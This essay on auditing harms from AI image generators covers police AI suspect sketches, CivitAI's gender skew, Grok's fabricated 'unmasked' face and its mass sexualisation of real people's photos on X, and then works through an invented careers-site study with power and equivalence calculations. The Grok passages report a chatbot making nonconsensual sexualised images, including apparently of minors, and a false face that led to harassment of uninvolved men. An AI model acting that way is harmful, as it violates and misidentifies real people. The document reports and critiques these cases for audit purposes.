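Forensic Sketch AI-rtist, the prototype that Luna and colleagues mention in connection with their police-sketch card, dates from a programming contest in December 2022. A user filled in a template with the suspect's gender, skin colour, hair, nose and so on, or typed a free description, and DALL-E 2 drew the face. Its two developers wanted to save the two to three hours that a sketch usually takes. They had no active users and no way to measure accuracy, according to VICE's *Developers Created AI to Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified*. Because the template asked for gender, DALL-E 2 could default to drawing a man only when the user typed a free description.

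Police in Goodyear, Arizona, began using AI-generated suspect sketches in 2025. KJZZ's *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI* (2025) reports that Officer Mike Bonasera put one of his own drawings into ChatGPT and was so impressed by the result that the department released an AI-generated sketch that April. It showed a man suspected of grabbing a girl, who escaped. A second picture later that year showed a man suspected of firing a gun. Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts* reports that the artist interviews the witness and draws the face by hand, then uses ChatGPT to make the drawing look like a photograph. Both pictures carried a notice that AI had generated them and that they did not depict a real person.

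Neither of the two AI-generated suspect images had led to an arrest when Phoenix New Times asked, but two cases are almost no evidence about whether the method works. If hand-drawn sketches led to an arrest in one case out of ten, two in a row would still fail 81% of the time. The police describe the images as investigative tools, not grounds for an arrest, and believe they attract more public attention, according to *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects*. A law professor who studies AI in policing knew of no other American department that made suspect images this way, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025).

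Goodyear's officers give ChatGPT a finished drawing, so counting the men and women it draws for "a robber" would test a task they don't give it. An auditor would learn more by comparing each drawing with its photo-like version and recording changes in features such as skin tone, age or nose shape. Phoenix New Times noticed that the first suspect looked strikingly like an AI-generated action figure of Bonasera that the department had posted a day earlier. One resemblance may be a coincidence, but an auditor could easily check whether the tool makes different faces look alike.

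Experts have suggested several ways that generated police sketches could do harm. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Phoenix New Times that people are skeptical of hand-drawn sketches but may trust a photo-like one too much. He was less worried about pictures that are obviously wrong than about ones with half a dozen subtle errors that nobody notices. Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told VICE that a realistic face could replace the witness's own hazy memory of the suspect. Psychologists could test these plausible mechanisms, but neither expert pointed to anyone the police had wrongly stopped because of a generated sketch.

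Two police forces have withdrawn related images. In October 2022 police in Edmonton, Canada, published a computer-generated face based on a suspect's DNA, then deleted it after criticism. The force's chief operating officer, quoted by VICE, apologised for putting the investigation ahead of the potential harm to the Black community. *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (Weston, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a sheriff in North Carolina took down an AI-altered picture connected with a break-in at a speedway and ended the practice. Neither image was a text-to-image sketch like those on the police card. The withdrawals are evidence that the forces used such images and then reconsidered, but not that an innocent person was arrested.

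A case from January 2026 comes closer to showing injury, although members of the public prompted the image. After a masked immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" him. Grok generated a fictitious face, which spread with a name. People then directed their anger at two uninvolved men with that name, a gun-shop owner in Missouri and a newspaper publisher in Minnesota, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026).

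The picture may not have caused the attacks on these men. NPR could not establish where the name came from, and the gun-shop owner said he had 20 inches of hair, which suggests that his attackers relied on the name and paid little attention to the face. To separate the effects of the name and the picture, a researcher would need to know how far the name had spread without the picture. If the picture did contribute, the harm came from a convincing but false face and had no obvious connection with how often Grok draws men or women.

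### Pictures that users choose to publish

Published pictures can have the opposite gender skew from the images in an audit. Weinmann and colleagues wrote their own prompts and found fewer women than men in the generated images. On CivitAI, a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, women outnumbered men by about six to one.

That figure comes from *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, which collected data on more than 40 million images posted up to December 2024. The researchers sampled 40,636 of them, spread evenly over time, and used a program to estimate the gender and age of the people shown. They combined these estimates with the site's own ratings, which run from suitable for all ages to the most explicit.

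| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people identified | 86% | 14% |
| Average estimated age | 23.7 | 31.2 |
| Share of images rated above "all ages" | 85% | 74% |

Most pictures of men were also rated above "all ages", so the gap in ratings between men and women is smaller than one might expect. But women appeared far more often, so they made up roughly 88% of the people in pictures with these ratings. The share of all images rated above "all ages" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

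Labeling errors may explain part of the 12-point difference in ratings. Software that detects explicit content wrongly flags pictures of women more often than pictures of men, and CivitAI relies partly on such software. The program that classifies gender has only two labels and may have counted some cartoon figures as people. However, such errors are very unlikely to turn an even split into a ratio of six to one.

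About 94% of the items CivitAI's users shared were adapters, small add-ons that change what a model draws. Of the models and adapters tagged "woman", 21% also had the tag "sexy", compared with 1.3% of those tagged "man". When prompted with only the word "woman" or "man", the ten most downloaded full models mostly drew women nude and often drew men in professional clothes.

An audit of the original model, before users modified it, could therefore be a poor guide to what people publish. For the same reason, a company that balanced how its model depicts people in different occupations would do little to change what appears on CivitAI. The site's users are also unlikely to be typical of people who make pictures with AI. The data include likes, a rough sign of interest, but they can't show how many people saw a picture or how it affected them.

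Research on social media examines images that a wider public may see. *Amplification of conventional female gender displays and reinforcement of Asian stereotypes* (2025), whose title gives its conclusion, analyzes the content of AI images of women in a public Facebook group. Rosenbaum (2025), in *I need husband*, describes bots that post pictures of women with impossible proportions, who are supposedly looking for a partner, to attract reactions. A sample of such posts partly reflects what gets clicks, and may differ a lot from what people ask generators for.

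*AI-Generated Images of Substance Use and Recovery* (Heley, Hom and Laestadius, 2026) examines how ChatGPT depicts addiction and recovery, because health organisations increasingly use generated pictures. The researchers made the pictures themselves, so the study shows what a clinic might get, but not what clinics have put in their leaflets. To find that out, someone would have to sample published leaflets and, ideally, the pictures that the designers rejected, since people's choices depend partly on what the generator offers them.

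### Sexualised images on X

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X asked Grok to sexualise people, often from real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Because many of the requests and images were public, outsiders could study both. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests. It found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

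The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in eleven days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million images, that percentage gives about 3 million sexualised ones. With a sample this large, chance could move the percentage by less than one point either way, but classification errors or a different definition of "sexualised" could move it much further.

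The injury to the people in the photographs doesn't depend on a comparison between groups. The Jakarta Post's *How AI generated sexual images cause real harm* (2026) describes how victims can feel humiliated and violated even though they know the picture is fake. It cites research linking the nonconsensual sharing of sexual images to psychological effects often comparable to those of sexual violence. That research concerns such images in general and did not follow Grok's victims, but the images harm people directly, and those people are identifiable.

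The 81% figure shows who was most affected, but it is a poor guide to a remedy. If Grok had also undressed as many men as women, the gender gap would have disappeared but more people would have been hurt. An auditor of this harm should count how often the system sexualises a real person without consent, with a target of zero for everyone.

### What incident reports miss

Incident databases collect cases like these, mostly from the news, and details can change between the original report and the database entry. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has an AI-generated summary that describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. The campaign group's count, as The Decoder reports it, covers sexualised images of any kind, and a program that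 analyses only the image can't determine whether the person in it consented or even exists. The abuse was clearly large in scale, but an auditor can't use this entry to establish the number of victims.

Even accurate reports don't give a rate of harm, because

reports = uses × share of uses that cause harm × share of harms that someone reports.

Suppose two generators each attract 50 reports. The first has a million uses, and people report one harm in ten, so there were 500 harms, or 0.05% of uses. The second has 100,000 uses, and people report one harm in a hundred, so there were 5,000 harms, or 5% of uses. The second causes harm at a hundred times the rate of the first, despite the equal number of reports. The company usually knows the number of uses from its logs, while outsiders have to guess. Nobody knows what share of harms goes unreported without looking for them.

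The share of cases that get reported probably varies a great deal between harms. Anyone can see that a picture of a Black Viking is wrong and post a screenshot within minutes, but people seldom report an absence, such as the lack of women in pictures of engineers. Incident reports are therefore likely to contain far more visible errors than absences, even if the absences do more harm.

Wrongful arrests after false face-recognition matches are injuries that can be traced to a system's output. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a botched investigation that cost one man $45,000 as well as his freedom. Another Florida man has sued several police agencies over a false match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. In such cases, the software matches an image to a particular person, officers act on the match,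 and the police and courts keep records. A generated sketch doesn't identify anyone, but it could lead to a similar arrest if police used it to search a face-recognition system. Phoenix New Times reports that some departments already run sketches through such systems, though Wessler warns that the technology isn't designed for this.

Tracing a man's arrest to a software match doesn't by itself establish that a demographic skew was to blame. An investigator would also have to show that the software makes more errors for his group, and that officers would not have arrested him without the match.

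In none of the cases involving generated images has anyone traced a material loss, such as an arrest, a lost job or lost money, to a measured skew in who appears in the pictures. The Grok case comes closest, with a measured gender gap and real victims, but the victims were hurt because users set out to sexualise them, and the documented injury is psychological. The lack of a traced case is only weak evidence that ordinary skews are harmless. For example, a girl who never considers a computing course has no reason to complain about the pictures in a careers leaflet, and may not remember seeing them.

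## One harm hypothesis worked through from wording to decision

This example uses an invented careers website for teenagers. Its pictures, visitors and results are also invented, but the calculations would be the same for a real site. About 30,000 girls aged 13 to 15 use the website each year, shortly before they choose their school subjects. It has 24 pages about engineering jobs, each with five pictures from an image generator. Someone complains that "the model is biased against women".

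### From a complaint to a hypothesis

The auditor might first rewrite the complaint as "the model draws too few women as engineers", which still describes only a pattern in the outputs. "The pictures put girls off engineering" adds an affected group and an outcome, but no study could refute it, because the effect could always be too small to detect.

A better version is "girls who see the unedited images report interest in engineering at least 0.2 standard deviations lower than girls who see balanced ones". A study could contradict this, but the auditor still has to specify which images, which girls and how the images might affect them.

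| Part of the hypothesis | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| System version | Version 4.1 of the generator, with the settings the site uses |
| Prompts | The site's own 24 prompts, such as "a civil engineer inspecting a bridge" |
| Audience | Girls aged 13 to 15 who use the site |
| Comparison | The same pages with equal numbers of men and women |
| Mechanism | Girls see few women and conclude that engineering is not for people like them |
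| Outcome | Average answer to six questions about interest in engineering, two weeks after the visit |
| Smallest effect of interest | A fall of 0.2 standard deviations |
| Result that would count against it | A 90% interval for the fall that lies entirely below 0.2 |

This would fit in the harm-hypotheses field of a THUMB card, though Luna and colleagues' entries for educational images are much shorter.

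The outcome is interest in engineering because a question about science in general could hide the effect. Women receive 21% of computer science and engineering degrees in the United States but more than 60% of degrees in biological sciences, according to Master, Meltzoff and colleagues (2025). *The STEM Stereotypes That Hold Students Back Aren’t What You Think* (Sparks, 2024) describes a large study of children's stereotypes that also suggests gender biases are deeper in engineering and computing than in maths.

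The mechanism comes from theories of how children learn about gender, which Olsson and Martiny (2018) explain in *Does Exposure to Counterstereotypical Role Models Influence Girls' and Women's Gender Stereotypes*. According to these theories, children observe what men and women do, form beliefs about which roles suit their own gender, and act accordingly. Studies that compare mothers' occupations with their daughters' aspirations have mixed results, and experiments with brief exposure mostly test how children learn, without showing that the effects last. The auditor should therefore measure whether girls feel they would belong in engineering as well as whether they are interested in it. If interest falls but the sense of belonging doesn't, the pictures may have worked in some other way; for example, the mostly male set might have looked duller.

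### Why 0.2

Primbs et al. (2022) argue that anyone who calls a small effect consequential needs evidence or at least a falsifiable argument. For the careers site, the auditor can estimate how many girls the effect would change the outcome for. Suppose the 10% of girls with the most interest in engineering go on to choose it. If every girl's interest fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed there, only 6.9% would still be above the old cut-off. Among 30,000 girls, that is about 920 fewer future engineers a year. This estimate is probably too high, because the effect of one visit is likely to fade, but it shows why an effect of 0.2 could matter.

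A fall of 0.1 would still mean about 490 fewer, so 0.2 is partly a compromise with the budget, and the auditor should say so in the plan.

A small pilot study can't settle the threshold either. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* gives an example from research comparing the vocabularies of old and young adults, in which studies of about 20 people can produce effects anywhere from −1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. A pilot is useful for checking whether girls understand the questions.

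### Testing the links in order

The auditor starts with the cheapest test and stops if a necessary link is missing.

**Does the skew appear in the site's own prompts?** It probably does. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave only the occupation's name. But the site's prompts are longer, and the site may use a different model. The auditor generates 20 pictures for each of the 24 prompts, and two people label them by eye. Of the 480 engineers, 62 look like women (13%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 16%). The auditor had decided beforehand to stop if the share was at least 40%, so the audit continues.

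Pooling the prompts gives the auditor enough pictures for a claim about the engineering pages as a whole. A claim about civil engineers alone would need more, such as the 100 per occupation that Gupta and Brown had.

The editors' selection reduces the skew but does not remove it. They choose one picture from every four. Of the 120 pictures they have published, 30 (25%) show women, which is about twice the 15 or 16 expected from random choice but still less than half of the total.

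The auditor must now replace "unedited" with "published" in the hypothesis, because the girls never see the unedited images. A test of the raw output, with 13% women, could find a harm that the site doesn't cause. The change is legitimate because no girl has yet answered a question about engineering.

**Do readers notice the images?** Participants in the experiments by Sim and colleagues had to look at every set of pictures before they could continue, but visitors to a website can scroll past them. The auditor could let a few dozen girls browse freely, show half of them the published pictures and half the balanced ones, and then ask them how many of the engineers were women. Similar answers from both groups would suggest that the girls paid little attention to the pictures. That result would be weaker evidence against the hypothesis than a balanced set of pictures, because people may absorb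 an impression they can't report.

Inattention also increases the number of girls the main study needs. If only half of the girls notice the pictures, and interest falls by 0.2 standard deviations among those who do, the average fall across all the girls is 0.1. Detecting a fall of 0.1 takes four times as many girls as detecting a fall of 0.2. The auditor shouldn't solve this by excluding girls who scrolled past, because the site's operators need to know its effect on all visitors.

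**Does interest change?** The site randomly assigns girls to the published or the balanced pages. The two sets of pictures should differ only in the gender of the people shown, otherwise the auditor might be measuring the effect of something else, such as how bright the workshops look. Sim and colleagues drew random pictures from a large pool for each participant, so no single picture could explain the result. *Rewiring the Code* (Gastaldi, 2025) uses a different method for a school trial in Italian and German. Four young professionals talk about their scientific or technical jobs on video, and AI editing makes the same person appear as a man or as a woman.

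A third group of classes in Gastaldi's trial watches videos without role models. The careers site doesn't need such a group, because it only has to choose between two sets of pictures.

### How many girls the test needs

For a test of whether two groups differ, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

Here d is the true difference, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning the study would detect a true difference of size d four times out of five. For d = 0.2, the formula gives about 393 girls per group. For d = 0.3, it gives about 175, and an exact calculation gives 176, the number Sim and colleagues planned for. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so d = 0.1 needs about 1,570 per group.

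This calculation is for detecting an effect. To show that any effect is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the number per group as

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 429

for 80% power to exclude effects beyond 0.2 in either direction, if the true effect is zero. Bounds of 0.1 would take 1,713 per group, which explains the compromise over the threshold. The auditor settles on 430. If a fifth of the girls don't return for the questions two weeks later, the site must recruit about 540 per group.

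These numbers assume that each girl gets her own random assignment. If whole classes see the same version, classmates' answers will resemble each other and each extra girl adds less information. Gastaldi allows for this with

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the class size and ICC measures how alike classmates are. With 15 pupils per class and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.70. The careers site would then need about 730 girls per group, or 49 classes with 15 girls in each. Gastaldi's own plan assumes about 370 pupils per group and can detect an effect of 0.27. It would have only about a 55% chance of detecting one of 0.2.

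### The plan and the number of hypotheses

Before collecting data, the auditor should preregister the study by filing a dated, public plan. The plan should state the final hypothesis, the main outcome, the number of girls in the study, the reasons for excluding anyone's answers and the statistical tests. Otherwise the auditor could try several outcomes, drop participants whose answers were inconvenient and present the preferred analysis as the one originally planned. The auditor can still explore the data afterwards, provided the report labels those results as exploratory.

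Gastaldi's registration contains a detailed plan but was first filed on 21 October 2025, exactly a year after the trial's stated start. Although an ethics committee had approved the research before it began, readers can't use the registry to check that Gastaldi chose the outcomes before seeing any answers.

Suppose the auditor measures interest, belonging, confidence and intended subjects, and the pictures affect none of them. If the four tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance limit by the number of tests, giving 1.25% for each. The site then needs about 558 girls per group to detect a difference of 0.2. Choosing interest as the one main outcome avoids the need for a larger sample, but then the auditor can't announce a harm on the basis of a significant result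 for one of the other three.

The correction applies to claims that at least one harm exists. To claim that *none* of the four outcomes falls by 0.2 or more, the site has to rule out such a fall for each one. That claim needs no correction because the requirement is already strict.

### Why a non-significant result is not enough

In *Effects of Videos With AI-Generated Images*, Romanik and Wegner (2025) ran an experiment close to this example. They tested scientifically gifted children aged 7 to 12 at a German university. Some attended programming workshops that included short videos with AI-generated pictures of diverse people in technical jobs, and others attended the same workshops without the videos. The researchers found no significant effect of the videos on interest, confidence, expectations or career aspirations.

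One group had only 64 children and the other 73. A simple comparison of groups this size has 80% power only for effects of about 0.48 standard deviations or more, so the result is compatible with a benefit or harm large enough to matter to a careers site. The result also concerns the effect of seeing the videos at all, not the effect of showing mostly men in them.

Researchers often misread such results as "no effect". Lakens found those words in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant test. The mistake is also convenient for a company accused of harm, because a smaller study is more likely to produce a non-significant result.

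CRAN's *An Introduction to t_TOST* notes that an equivalence test swaps the null and alternative hypotheses. The auditor starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the threshold and needs enough data to reject that assumption. A careless study with few girls would therefore usually fail to clear the site.

### Three possible results

With 430 girls per group, the 90% interval extends about 0.11 standard deviations on either side of the measured fall. The auditor applies a rule like the one Rahman and colleagues use for a generator's output.

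Interest in engineering is 0.35 standard deviations lower among girls who saw the published pictures, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.46. The whole interval is above 0.2, so the evidence supports the hypothesis, and the site should replace the pictures. The result doesn't show whether fewer girls will choose engineering. Finding that out would require following up their actual choices, as Gastaldi plans to do with enrolment records where this is permitted.

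Interest is 0.03 lower, and the interval for the reduction runs from −0.08 to 0.14. This excludes the chosen effect size of 0.2, so a single visit probably doesn't reduce interest by that much or more. The result doesn't show that the site's pictures have no effect, because the interval includes a fall of 0.1. It also doesn't apply to a textbook whose pictures pupils see all year.

The result is **inconclusive** if interest is 0.16 lower, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.27. An ordinary test would find a significant difference, so the pictures probably do reduce interest, but the fall could be larger or smaller than 0.2. A campaigner could truthfully announce a significant effect while the company truthfully says the evidence doesn't support the hypothesis, so the auditor should publish the interval and explain both statements.

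The table shows how often a study of this size would give each verdict.

| True fall in interest | Harm supported | 0.2 or more excluded | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 1% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | Under 1% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 43% | Under 1% | 57% |
| 0.4 | 90% | Under 1% | 10% |

If there is no effect, the chance of excluding a harm is 90% here, compared with 80% in Lakens's calculation, because the site doesn't also have to exclude a rise in interest.

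The study distinguishes well between no effect and a fall of 0.4, but poorly between falls of 0.1 and 0.3. This is because its power calculation, which assumed an effect of 0.2, was for showing only that the fall is greater than zero. Supporting the stronger claim that the fall is at least 0.2 requires what *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* calls minimum-effect testing. If the true fall were 0.3, the site would need about 1,240 girls per group for an 80% chance of supporting the hypothesis.

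### Replacing the pictures before the test is finished

Suppose the test takes six months. Meanwhile, the editors could replace 30 pictures of men with pictures of women at $10 each, or $300 in all. The auditor thinks there is only a 10% chance that the current pictures reduce interest by 0.2.

If they do, the earlier calculation implies about 460 fewer future engineers among the 15,000 girls who visit in those six months. The expected number is 10% of that, or 46. Replacing the pictures now therefore costs about $6.50 for each girl it is expected to keep in engineering. The site doesn't need an exact value for a girl's career to decide this is worth it. The estimate of 460 may be far too high, but even if it were ten times too high, the cost would be $65 per girl.

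Retraining the generator might cost $200,000. On the same assumptions, that is about $4,300 per girl, with a 90% chance of no benefit, so waiting for evidence is more reasonable in this case.

Whether the test is worth paying for depends on who pays. *Sample Size Justification* points out that the cost of collecting data can outweigh the benefit, especially when more data wouldn't change the conclusion. Even a perfect test could save the site at most $300, the cost of replacing pictures that were harmless, but it could save the generator's maker up to $200,000. The site should therefore replace the pictures without running the test, while the maker, or a group of careers sites, has a good reason to fund it.

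The calculation leaves out any harm the new pictures might cause. The site should check for such harm before it publishes them, which requires a different kind of hypothesis.

### A second hypothesis about insult

When the editors add "woman" to their prompts, the generator might draw female engineers posing in heavy make-up while a man operates the machine. The auditor therefore writes a second hypothesis: "Women who work as engineers rate the new pictures of female engineers as less respectful than the site's pictures of men in the same jobs, by at least 0.3 standard deviations."

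This hypothesis doesn't involve any later change in girls' interest. The auditor can test it by asking each woman to rate both kinds of picture, as Wang and colleagues did when they asked people to rate different software mistakes. Comparing each woman's two sets of ratings removes the differences between harsh and generous raters, so the study can be much smaller. About 96 women would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power, or to exclude a difference that large if the true difference were zero. The standard deviation is calculated from the differences between each woman's two average ratings.

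Wang and colleagues paid $1.25 for five minutes. At that rate, paying 96 women for 20 minutes each would cost $480. Engineers may expect higher pay, but the study would still cost far less than the experiment on girls.

An average could hide one very offensive picture, so the auditor should also record objections to each picture. If 5% of women engineers would object to a picture, the chance that at least one of 96 of them, chosen at random, objects is about 99%. The editors can then read the reasons and replace the picture without waiting for a majority to dislike it.

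The reasons matter because people object to stereotypes on different grounds. When Wang and colleagues asked why a stereotype was harmful, 40% of the substantive answers were that it makes people look bad for doing something, as when a man cooks dinner, and 26% were that it prescribes what people should do. For the careers site, "she is only there to look pretty" is a good reason to remove a picture, but "women don't do this job" is not.

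Engineers can't speak for teenage girls, so a smaller panel of girls should rate the pictures too. The engineers' objections still count even if the main experiment rules out a 0.2 fall in interest.

### Consent and cost

The main experiment involves children, and the auditor can't fully explain its purpose beforehand without affecting their answers, so other safeguards matter more. In Gastaldi's trial, parents give consent in advance, an ethics committee and the school authorities have approved the research, the researchers anonymise the data, and pupils get a short debrief at the end. The careers site should also ask the girls themselves for consent and let them stop at any time. The debrief should explain that AI made the pictures and that the mix of men and women was part of the test.

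A website could avoid all this by showing different pages to different visitors without telling them. This would be cheap, and the visitors would be typical of the site's users, whereas parents who sign consent forms may have daughters who are already keen on science. But the company would be testing a suspected harm on children without anyone's permission. With consent, the risk seems small, because one group of girls sees only what the site already publishes, the other sees pictures that are probably better, and nobody needs to see a specially made set without any women.

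Sim and colleagues paid adults $5 for 15 minutes. If the site pays about 1,080 girls $5 each for the visit and another $5 to each of the 860 who return, the total is about $9,700. Staff time and recruitment through schools would probably cost more than that.

The site can save money by asking the girls about their interests several weeks before the visit, among questions about many other jobs. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones would multiply the number of girls needed by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, reducing it from 430 per group to about 220.

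### Who words the hypothesis

A company that expects a test to find harm can choose a hypothesis that is unlikely to be confirmed. "The pictures cause girls to abandon engineering careers" would take years to test. "The pictures reduce teenagers' interest in science" includes boys and biology, which would dilute an effect on girls' interest in engineering. The company could also compare its published pages, which show 25% women, to an alternative that shows only 30%.

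The easiest way to rig the test is to raise the threshold for harm. With bounds of 0.5, an equivalence test needs only about 70 girls per group. If the true fall were 0.2, such a study would still rule out "harm" about 55% of the time. The company could then truthfully announce that its pictures had passed a preregistered test.

Ordinary research advice can have the same result. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical grounds for a threshold use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. This is sensible for a psychologist with a fixed budget, but in an audit it would reward a company for spending less. With 100 girls per group, the threshold would be about 0.41.

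Campaigners can make the opposite choices, such as measuring twenty outcomes, setting a tiny threshold, or asking girls directly how harmful they find the pictures. Primbs et al. warn that some arguments for why small effects matter could justify taking *any* small effect seriously.

Preregistration prevents either side from changing the wording later, but doesn't make the original wording fair. Someone other than the company should therefore approve the outcome, the comparison and the threshold, after hearing from girls, parents and women engineers. The company will still have to supply some evidence, such as the prompts and the editors' rejected pictures. Rahman and colleagues suggest that when evidence comes from a model's provider, the auditor should fix the method in advance and check the provider's records against it. Their work doesn't cover the auditor's independence, so the site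 would need a separate arrangement for that.

If the parties can't agree on a threshold, they should plan the study for the smallest one proposed. A study of 430 girls per group gives an interval narrow enough to compare with a threshold of either 0.2 or 0.5, but a study of 70 per group is too small for 0.2.
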